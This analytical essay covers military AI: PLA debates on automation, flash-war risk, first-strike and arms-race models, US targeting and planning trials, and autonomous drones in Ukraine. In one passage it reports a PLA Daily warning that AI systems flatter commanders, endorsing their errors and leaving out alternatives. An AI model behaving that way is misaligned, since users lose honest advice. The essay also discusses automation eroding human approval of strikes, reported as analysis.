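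Chinese officers still disagree about how far automation should go. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the army's engineering university, urged the PLA in 2026 to use AI to automate decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026). PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms", 2026) is more cautious. It says that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through new organisation, tactics and command, and that a technical lead does not by itself produce fighting power.

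The most detailed recent account is *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November 2026 article in China Military Online on how "intelligentized" forces evolve. It argues that central command is too slow for such a war. It proposes setting rules of engagement and limits of authority beforehand, then letting many small units and machines decide within them. It predicts that people will move from in the loop to on it, and perhaps eventually out of it. It also warns that poisoned data or a cyberattack could make one part fail, and that automated decisions could spread the failure until the whole system collapsed. One of its remedies is to hand a decision back to a person whenever the software's confidence is low. That would catch errors the software registers as uncertain, but an adversarial attack can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

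Other warnings concern AI's effect on its users. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argues that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that another PLA Daily article warned that AI systems tend to flatter their users, endorsing a commander's errors and leaving out alternatives.

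Lim adds that President Xi Jinping has removed five of the six officers he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, which gives frightened subordinates more reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Planning software that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggerations, a problem that the newspaper never mentions. Systems that work mainly from sensor data, such as image recognition, should be affected much less.

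Some Chinese authors share Western critics' fear that fast weapons reward whoever shoots first. One is Hu, who designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), he and Rong argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task, would favour attack so strongly that striking first would become the best defence. They also argue that countries behind in the race would probably field weapons that were not ready. They see a dilemma in deterrence, because AI without the authority to fire deters an enemy much less, but granting that authority lets machines decide who lives.

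These writings only partly support Work's hypothesis about authoritarian armies. Chinese authors discuss removing people from the loop, but for eight years their official newspaper has carried promises to keep people in it, for reasons that would be familiar to an American officer.

### From flash crash to flash war

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Paul Scharre of CNAS discussed the Chinese idea of a singularity and argued that its danger was already visible on Wall Street, where trading programs react in microseconds and occasionally make prices crash within minutes. The military equivalent of such a crash would be a flash war.

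His main precedent is the crash of 6 May 2010, which US market regulators reconstructed in a joint report that year. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The firm had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These traders avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell too, largely to one another. That raised the trading volume, which made the first program sell faster.

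In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. There were almost no other buyers left. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. Shares of some companies kept falling for several minutes, in extreme cases to a penny, and the Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9 per cent on the day. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

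Each of the main programs followed its instructions, and the damage came from the way they interacted. People did not reliably help. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* notes that investors made the fall worse by selling in alarm.

A military version might begin with two navies whose drones patrol the same strait. One drone flies too close to a ship, and the ship's software jams it. The drone's software treats jamming as the first stage of an attack and alerts the drones nearby, which close in. The ship's defences, now facing several fast objects, open fire. Each program has followed a defensible rule, but the two sides are fighting before any officer has looked at a screen.

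The comparison with trading understates the danger in some ways. An exchange can halt everyone's trading because everyone trades through it, but nobody has authority over both navies, and a sinking can't be undone the way a trade can be cancelled. Traders also share a rulebook and a market they can study, whereas each navy hides its code from the other, so nobody can test how the two sets of programs will behave together.

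In other ways war is much slower than a market. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. A missile takes minutes to arrive, a warship that has emptied its launch tubes usually has to return to port, and most governments reserve big decisions for a few senior people. These delays interrupt the cycle of reaction and give leaders a chance to stop. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 went no further because officers had a few minutes and used them to check their sensors. Cyber operations have the fewest such delays, so they are the closest military equivalent of the flash crash.

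A whole war therefore seems unlikely to escalate at machine speed while it depends on ships, aircraft and ammunition. A flash battle is more plausible. It could be over in ten minutes and leave two governments with hundreds of dead, damaged forces and no clear idea of who started it. Leaders would then have time to pause, but they would be under great pressure to retaliate.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law piece, co-written by a serving US Army battalion commander, proposes a treaty to create an automatic brake on escalation. The treaty would define a measure of escalation based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. When the measure rose too fast, automated systems on every side would scale back attacks while their sensors kept running. The piece concedes that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold or take what it wanted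 before the pause, but it accepts the risk of small defeats to avoid a large war. A government about to lose a fleet may reject that trade, and could disable its own brake with a software change that no inspector would notice.

### The pressure to strike first

A flash war starts by accident, but automation might also give governments a sound reason to start a war on purpose. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, examined both dangers in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They argued that autonomous weapons would spread quickly, because makers could use commercial parts and software is easy to copy, and that this would lead countries to arm themselves against each other. Their worst case is a crisis in which two swarms patrol close to each other, and a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame sets off an exchange of fire. When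 satellites gave Stanislav Petrov a similar false alarm in 1983, he had minutes to doubt it. A swarm that waited for a person to check might be destroyed first, so both sides would want their swarms to fire at once. Altmann and Sauer concluded that countries should agree to keep such weapons under human control.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, was less certain of the outcome. His article *When Speed Kills* (2019) separates the effects of speed from those of reduced human control. Speed makes governments more afraid of losing a war in its first hours, which gives them a reason to attack first. Reduced control makes an accident harder to stop. Secrecy worsens both problems, because a government cannot judge the software in a rival's drone from the outside and may prepare for the worst. But commanders have selfish reasons to reject weapons they cannot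 predict or control, which could slow an arms race.

Patriot's history supports both halves of Horowitz's argument, because the Army distrusted the automatic mode but crews switched it on once Iraqi Scuds arrived.

Jacquelyn Schneider, another political scientist, described a related temptation that does not depend on accidents. In a 2019 article, she called it the capability/vulnerability paradox. A digital network makes a force much stronger, and the force comes to depend on it. If the network is also easy to attack, an enemy has a strong reason to hit it first.

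Suppose a force has a fighting strength of 10 with its network and 4 without it, and its enemy has a strength of 7. The enemy would lose an ordinary battle but could win by disabling the network first. The force may therefore decide to attack while its network still works. Both sides have a reason to move early in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. If the force could still fight at a strength of 8 without its network, the enemy would gain far less from disabling it.

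This happens to the fictional destroyer of 2018, which the attackers blind before they send the drones. Allen and Husain propose better cyber defence. Schneider's argument also supports limiting how much a force depends on any one system and practising fighting without it, which costs money and gives up some speed. Militaries now face this choice in practice, because AI infrastructure has since come under real attack.

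### Cheap prediction and human judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, challenged a different part of the case for speed. They argued that the AI of the time only made prediction easier. By prediction they meant filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. A decision also requires data, an action and judgement, by which they meant deciding what matters and how much. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheaper, demand for the others tends to rise. Similarly, easier prediction should make good data and good judgement more valuable.

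Suppose, for example, that the software gives a 94 per cent chance that the vehicle beside the warehouse is a launcher, and that 94 of every 100 vehicles given that figure really are launchers. Whether to strike also depends on the value of destroying a launcher, *B*, and the harm done by bombing a crane truck, *C*. If *p* is the chance that the vehicle is a launcher, a strike makes sense only when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*).

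An officer who considers the mistake nine times as bad as the success is good needs a 90 per cent chance of success. The score meets that threshold, so she should strike. If families are sheltering in the warehouse and she considers the mistake 49 times as bad, she needs 98 per cent and should hold fire, even though the photograph and the score are the same. With faster software she faces this decision sooner and more often, but somebody still has to set *B* and *C*.

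Goldfarb and Lindsay thought automation could work well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. Where the goal is disputed, they thought people and machines should work together if the data are good, and people should decide if the data are poor. They warned that a clear goal with poor data was likely to lead to premature automation, because the task looks easier to automate than it is. Data in war are often poor because major wars are rare and differ from one another, and because the enemy tries to deceive the sensors. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected opponents to target data and judgement as weak points, which could make wars longer and more confused.

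Chinese officers have come to a similar view. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a 3 December article on the skills commanders need, credits algorithms with fast calculation and pattern recognition but leaves value judgements and ultimate responsibility to people.

Believers in hyperwar can reply that people may make their judgements in advance, as a Phalanx crew does by switching its gun to automatic. This works if the crew has foreseen the situations that matter, which the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had not. Language models complicate the argument further, because they now draft whole plans and recommend one. Ranking those plans requires some weighting of lives, time and ammunition, even if no officer chose it, so judgement is still necessary but harder to see.

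### Why rivals may automate anyway

A simple two-player game shows one reason either military might go ahead even though the dangers are well known on both sides of the Pacific. Each side chooses whether to automate without knowing what the other will do. A side does best, scoring 3, if it alone automates. If neither automates, each scores 2. If both do, each scores 1, because the advantages cancel out and the danger remains. A side that holds back while its rival automates scores 0.

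| | Side B holds back | Side B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A holds back** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Side A automates** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

By automating, side A gets 3 instead of 2 if side B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B also automates. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both automate and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 2 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

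So far the game leaves out accidents in a side's own systems. Let *c* be the expected damage to that side, meaning the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. Automating then earns 3 − *c* if the rival holds back and 1 − *c* if the rival automates too. Holding back earns 2 and 0 in the same cases. So whatever the rival does, automating is better if *c* is less than 1, holding back is better if *c* is more than 1, and the two are equal if *c* is exactly 1.

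Suppose an accident would do damage of 8 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Then *c* is 0.8, both sides still automate, and each gets 0.2. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, *c* is 1.2, both hold back, and each gets 2. Slightly worse technology leaves both sides ten times better off because the added risk deters them from automating.

The trap is worse if each side's accidents lower its rival's payoff by 0.8 as well as its own, as they might if they led to a wider war. When both sides automate, each now gets −0.6, which is worse than anything in the table. Yet a side that held back alone would get −0.8, because its rival's accidents would still harm it. Automating remains the better choice for each side, since it counts only the harm to itself.

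In practice a government acts on its estimate of *c*, which may be poor. If the true figure is 1.2 but a hurried test programme puts it at 0.5, the government will automate against its own interest. Even a purely selfish military therefore has a reason to test thoroughly. Researchers have since tried to observe some of the dangers directly, in simulated crises with human players and language models.

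The numbers also depend on the assumption that automating first brings victory. The threshold for *c* is 1 because automating always gains exactly 1. If being first to automate brought only half that military advantage, an expected accident cost of 0.5 would be enough to deter a sensible government from automating, and if it brought none, there would be no dilemma. The choice is also rarely all or nothing. A navy can automate its last-ditch defence against missiles and still require an officer's approval for every attack.

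Rivals who face each other year after year can also avoid this outcome if each promises to hold back for as long as the other does. A side that cheats earns 3 instead of 2 in that round, then 1 instead of 2 in every later round. With these payoffs and no accident costs, the promise is worth keeping if a side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But each side must be able to detect cheating. Satellites can count missile silos, whereas a single software setting may be all that distinguishes a drone that waits for approval from one that does not.

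## Trials in targeting, air combat and planning, 2017 to 2025

The US military began testing the software while theorists argued over hyperwar. In its trials, programs repeatedly finished one step of an attack far faster than people could. There is less evidence about the quality of the results, and most of it comes from the organisations that ran the trials.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Robert Work signed a memo that set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations. He put a Marine intelligence officer, Drew Cukor, in charge. Cukor had persuaded him to focus the Third Offset on AI. Their effort became Project Maven.

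The trials began with the tedious job of watching drone video. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching it for small signs of a threat. Maven's engineers trained models to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google supplied some of the early software, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested.

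Stanley calls the engineers' original idea "correct but insufficient". The models could find objects, but analysts still had to turn between eight unconnected screens and pass their findings along in PowerPoint slides. The engineers went to work alongside the analysts and soldiers and rebuilt the software to cover the whole job. Palantir built the eventual product, the Maven Smart System, which is now the US military's main AI-assisted platform for intelligence and targeting. It highlights possible targets in images, sends strike requests up the chain of command and stores the damage assessments afterwards. US forces later used this decision-support system on a large scale in the war with Iran.

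### Twenty people and two thousand

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters for units that deploy at short notice, did much to shape the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps headquarters, according to the U.S. Department of War. General John Cogbill said at a conference covered by MeriTalk (2024) that the original task was to search a wide area with sensors, use AI to pick out possible targets, and pass them digitally to whoever would shoot. Later exercises ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets.

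The best-known result comes from CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). It reports that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many people consider the most efficient targeting cell in US history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

This claim is about labour rather than speed, and it is hard to check. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise, but the paper is mainly about how the corps got the software built. It doesn't define "performance" or give the number of runs, the times or the error rate. The 2003 cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy who moved and hid, and some of its staff probably did work that an exercise doesn't need. But the gap in staffing is so wide that even if only one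 in ten of the 2,000 did comparable work, the corps still managed with a tenth as many people as that smaller group.

An army can use such a saving to employ fewer people or to attack more targets, and Army leaders have chosen the second. Probasco describes their goal of making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 made all of them and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

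During the exercises, soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. The corps updated its software in 90-day cycles and had the developers nearby, but a unit in combat may not have developers nearby to help.

At the Army's Project Convergence, first held in the Arizona desert in 2020, software sorted data from satellites and drones and recommended a weapon for each target. Army officials said it cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. That figure measures only time and does not distinguish real targets from decoys.

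### How much one fast step saves

Making one step of an attack much faster may do little to shorten the whole attack. Suppose a kill chain takes 10 hours, and analysts spend four of them studying images. Software that does the analysis 100 times faster finishes it in 2.4 minutes, but the other six hours remain, so the whole attack is only about 1.7 times faster. Instant analysis would make almost no further difference.

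Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. Here *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 100, which gives 1.66.

The same law applies to Project Convergence. Cutting 20 minutes to 20 seconds would shorten a 10-hour chain by about 3 per cent, but it would shorten a half-hour chain by about two-thirds, to just over 10 minutes. Speeding up the final steps therefore matters most against targets that soldiers have only just found, such as artillery that has opened fire.

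Faster detection can also create a queue for human approval. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes people as a possible "chokepoint" on speed. If software finds 60 possible launchers an hour and the officers who approve strikes can properly examine only 10, then after six hours 300 cases are waiting, and the newest will wait 30 hours. If launchers move after an hour, most of the extra detections are useless. The commander can appoint more officers, give each case less time, sort the queue by software or let the software act without approval. All but the first reduce human scrutiny, so a faster search can put pressure on this safeguard even if nobody meant to weaken it.

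### Five fights in a simulator

In air combat, one pilot or program does everything within seconds, so there is no such queue. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether software could do this job in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights, and the winning program then fought a human pilot.

The contest's organisers, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that they trained their most advanced practice opponent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty and gradually favours what works. It fought earlier versions of itself in a simulator that ran faster than real time, which lets a program go through far more fights than a pilot could fly in a career. Whenever it won often enough, the system saved a copy as a new opponent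 and continued training.

Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its program then flew against "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's elite F-16 instructor course, who used a virtual-reality headset. The program won all five fights, usually with very accurate gunfire from the front as the two aircraft first met. Banger lasted longer in the last fight by manoeuvring hard out of the program's path.

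The program's five wins in five fights are good evidence that it was better than this pilot in this simulator, even though the sample is small. If the two had been evenly matched and each fight independent, the program would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five.

The simulator made the task much easier for a program by supplying "perfect state information", which DeMay and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The program always knew where its opponent was, whereas a pilot in combat has to keep the enemy in sight or on radar and can lose track of it. The headset gave Banger much of the same information, but he had to read it off a display while flying. He also had a fake stick and a virtual seat, as C4ISRNET noted. A pilot in such a seat feels none of the force of a tight turn, which makes flying less tiring but removes a cue about what the aircraft is doing.

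The program also had fewer rules to follow. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the contest for DARPA, said it would "take shots that we would never take in our training environments". According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), nobody had yet trained the programs to respect safety limits, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet. Some of Banger's caution would have been inappropriate in a real war, so part of the program's advantage may have been genuine, but some of the risks it took might have caused a collision.

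### Real aircraft, and a missing score

DARPA moved the work to a real aircraft in December 2022. Its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, and flew it several times over a few days. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said such flights were critical for checking how far real flight differs from the simulator.

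The X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the software almost daily. According to the U.S. Air Force, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. The jet flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks that September. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Defense News reports that the two pilots supervising from inside the X-62A never had to take over.

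Officials refused to say how often the software won, so the only public score comes from an unrealistic simulator. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the purpose was to show that the Air Force could test such software safely, and the flights are good evidence of that. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, was confident enough to ride in the jet on 2 May 2024, according to a press release from Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that ran AlphaDogfight.

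Dogfighting is close to an ideal task for a machine, because the goal is clear, the physics is well understood and reaction time matters. The programs also never had to judge whether the other aircraft was an enemy. That judgement went wrong aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg and in the Patriot batteries of 2003.

### Twenty-five per cent right, 90 per cent sure

Software that identifies targets performed less well. In September 2021, Kendall said the Air Force had for the first time used AI in a live operational kill chain, to recognise targets automatically, according to Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023). In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the Air Force's intelligence staff described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

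The program did well at first on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but its confidence rating was 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Simpson, who blamed the training data. He was describing a change of sensor and viewing angle, though Military Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions". He did not say how many images were used or give a score for human analysts on the same images.

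This is a clear case of brittleness. An image-recognition program learns by adjusting its internal numbers until it labels its training pictures correctly. If nearly all the pictures show missiles at a slant, it may come to rely on a long outline and the shadow beside it. The same missile looks like a thin bar from above. A simple classifier still has to choose a label, and its confidence score usually reflects how far that label outscored the others, so that score can be very high even for a picture unlike any it has trained on.

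False confidence can do more harm than low accuracy. The officer described earlier thinks a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a successful one is good, so she needs a 90 per cent chance of success. This program's score is high enough for her to strike. But if only 25 of every 100 objects are missiles, she gets 25 successes and 75 mistakes, and the mistakes do as much harm as 675 successes would do good. Her reasoning is sound, but the score is wrong. If the program had been right just as rarely but had reported 25 per cent, she would have had reason to look again.

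The obvious remedy is more varied training data, but militaries struggle to get it. Nobody can film Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, as makers of driverless cars can film pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures, but these help only with the angles and weather the developers thought to include. Simpson wanted the Air Force to keep developing targeting software, though the test also suggests how an enemy might fool it on purpose.

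### Battle plans in seconds

By 2025 the Air Force was testing software on a broader task, deciding what to do about a target and which forces to use. That year it ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and an Air Force team wrote much of the software during the experiments. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, worked through simulated fights with and without it.

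| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Decide which actions are possible and permissible against an object | Choose weapons for a target | Plan a sequence of actions, such as a bomber's route and support |
| **Software teams** | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| **Speed** | Decisions seven times faster | Options in about 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
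| **Quality** | Errors "on par" with people's | Officially on par with people's, but some options unworkable | 97 per cent workable for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

The figures for the first experiment come from Henley (2025), an Air Force press article titled *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. But the staff fought first without the tools and then with them in a similar scenario, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have been an ordinary precaution. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* adds that the organisers kept the scenarios unclassified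 so that companies could take part, which presumably excluded secret details of real weapons and defences.

The reported speed advantage in DASH 2 depends heavily on what one counts. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced 10 options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. By elapsed time, the software was 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option and got 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind DASH, gave a figure of 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. None of these accounts explains exactly when timing started and stopped.

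Accounts of quality differ too. Henley's official article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on a par with people's. Claude was less positive, saying that not all the options would work. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might assign a heat-seeking weapon to a target in cloudy weather, when the weapon's sensor would struggle to see it. That option would look sensible to a person checking it who didn't consider the weather. Claude blamed such errors on the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in every factor.

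Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said a single fix would have raised that above 90. At 70 per cent, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid. An officer who spent 10 seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read all 300. The software ranked its options so that nobody had to, so the share of valid options near the top matters far more than the overall share, but the Air Force did not include that figure in its published results.

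DASH 3 produced the strongest result for the software. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were workable 97 per cent of the time, twice the rate for people, and the organisers saw no invented facts. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast with other recent tests. But the official article compares the best tool with typical human performance, and omits the number of plans and the average for all the tools. The official speeds also differ slightly, since Ohlund said the software was "up to 90% faster", which would cut 19 minutes to about two, not to the reported time of less than one. An American lieutenant who took part described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

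The organisers also added weather by hand, mostly as closed airfields and delays, because the simulation could not fully include it. DASH 3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described two months after DASH 2.

If the tasks in DASH 3 were like those in DASH 2, people may have scored badly because the work was new to them. In DASH 2, Air Force staff were asked to use Navy destroyers, Army missile batteries, satellites and cyber weapons, and one sergeant told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. This lack of training is a good reason to want software that covers every service's weapons, but it also means that the software's most useful suggestions may be the ones that the person approving them is least able to judge.

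Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's battle-network programmes, favoured restricting AI to narrow tasks for this reason. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that on such tasks people have a fairly good sense of what the answer should look like and can catch a bad one. Checking reduces the speed advantage, however. If an officer spends nine minutes reviewing a plan, whether a person or a machine wrote it, using AI cuts the total time from 28 minutes to 10. That is a worthwhile gain, but it makes the process almost three times faster rather than 19 times.

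The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026 and began combining several tools in one exercise (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, the official account of the July 2026 round, claims a significantly faster kill chain but gives no times or error rates. Officials quoted in it say they designed the process to move proven tools onto the classified networks that crews would use in a major war.

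## Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine and in US tests, 2022 to 2026

The Air Force ran its planning experiments without an enemy trying to break the software. Drone crews on both sides in Ukraine have faced one since 2022, with radio jamming among its main weapons. Both armies turned to autonomy mostly so that a drone could finish its attack after jamming cut it off from its pilot, and less for speed.

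### Why jamming favours autonomy

The typical weapon of the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends live video to its pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the frequencies that carry the commands, video or GPS signal, and the drone crashes or drifts off course.

Jamming works best at the end of the flight, when the drone is near the jammer and far from its pilot, because a radio signal weakens roughly with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the noise reaches the drone about 1,600 times as strong as the commands. A portable jammer can therefore protect a tank. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which Kateryna Bondar wrote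 after dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials, puts the radius of such jammers at 200 to 300 metres. Bigger ones run on large generators and cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

A drone can switch frequencies or use a relay to get round some of this. It can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal to jam. Alternatively, the drone's own computer can take over from the pilot. Both armies have increasingly worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group.

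### From lock to impact

Drone makers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems. Before an attack, the pilot enters a PIN code, without which Russian troops who capture the drone cannot use its targeting functions. The pilot then flies by hand, watching a display that compares the strength of the radio signal with the background noise. When the noise begins to exceed the signal, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area.

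The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on, and the onboard computer takes over the flying. In a similar system from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, flipping one switch puts a red square around a moving truck. One program follows the truck through the video, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left. Steering this way needs no radio link, so the drone keeps flying at the target if the link fails. While the link works, a VGI-9 pilot can still adjust the drone's aim towards thinner armour.

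Because a person picked the truck, the Pentagon would class the drone as semi-autonomous, even if the link fails before the pilot notices that the truck is an ambulance.

Faster reactions help against moving vehicles. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the truck used to be. Onboard guidance avoids the lag, and the VGI-9 can reportedly hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. But its precision is modest, and operators expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means striking a tank somewhere and perhaps only disabling it.

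### Recognition, swarms and weapons that choose

News reports use "AI drone" for machines that do different things. Target-recognition software finds and labels objects in the video so that the pilot doesn't have to spot them. A speaker in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) said the software detects a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. CSIS also gives one kilometre as the average range in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions.

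The range gives little indication of how many targets the software misses. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said in an interview carried by Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half" of targets because the rest are camouflaged. CSIS says AI can see through camouflage and decoys that fool people, but it also lists both among the main obstacles to AI. Matviyuk is more persuasive because he is admitting a weakness in the kind of drone he sells. He thought the software would do better in a large offensive, when vehicles have to leave cover. Developers keep retraining it on new combat footage to make it less brittle.

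A group of drones is a swarm only if the drones exchange information, divide up the work and adjust to one another. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control. CSIS found only small swarming experiments in 2025. In mid-2026 Bondar and Matt Mande, also of CSIS, found that a typical strike by a single FPV drone still took three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander.

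There are few documented cases of drones choosing their own targets. Ukrainian officials believe one did on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises the evidence, which The New York Times gathered from Ukrainian investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that exploded near the petrol station flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal, so they were probably not coordinating as a swarm. Investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars in the wreckage. The one from the strike was unencrypted, so experts could read its stored terrain images and the code listing the targets it had been trained to attack.

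An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was supposed to find a propane tank by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a nearby building and never reached its target. The civilians died because someone chose to attack a petrol station in a city and the drone then navigated badly, apparently not because the software mistook them for a tank. The label "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) fits the final approach better than the whole attack. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the hardware showed its product, but said it does not sell the part in Russia and cannot trace every resold unit.

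Ukraine apparently tested fully autonomous attack drones earlier. Aero Center's chief executive, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, described one test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode that attacked any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), which relays reports by New Scientist and Ars Technica. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* dates the test to two years before it was reported in June 2026 and adds that the drones destroyed a truck. The account comes from the drones' maker, and nobody has shown how they compared with human pilots. Matviyuk, also of Aero Center, says an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians. A Ukrainian commander likewise said his pilots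 use only semi-autonomous drones.

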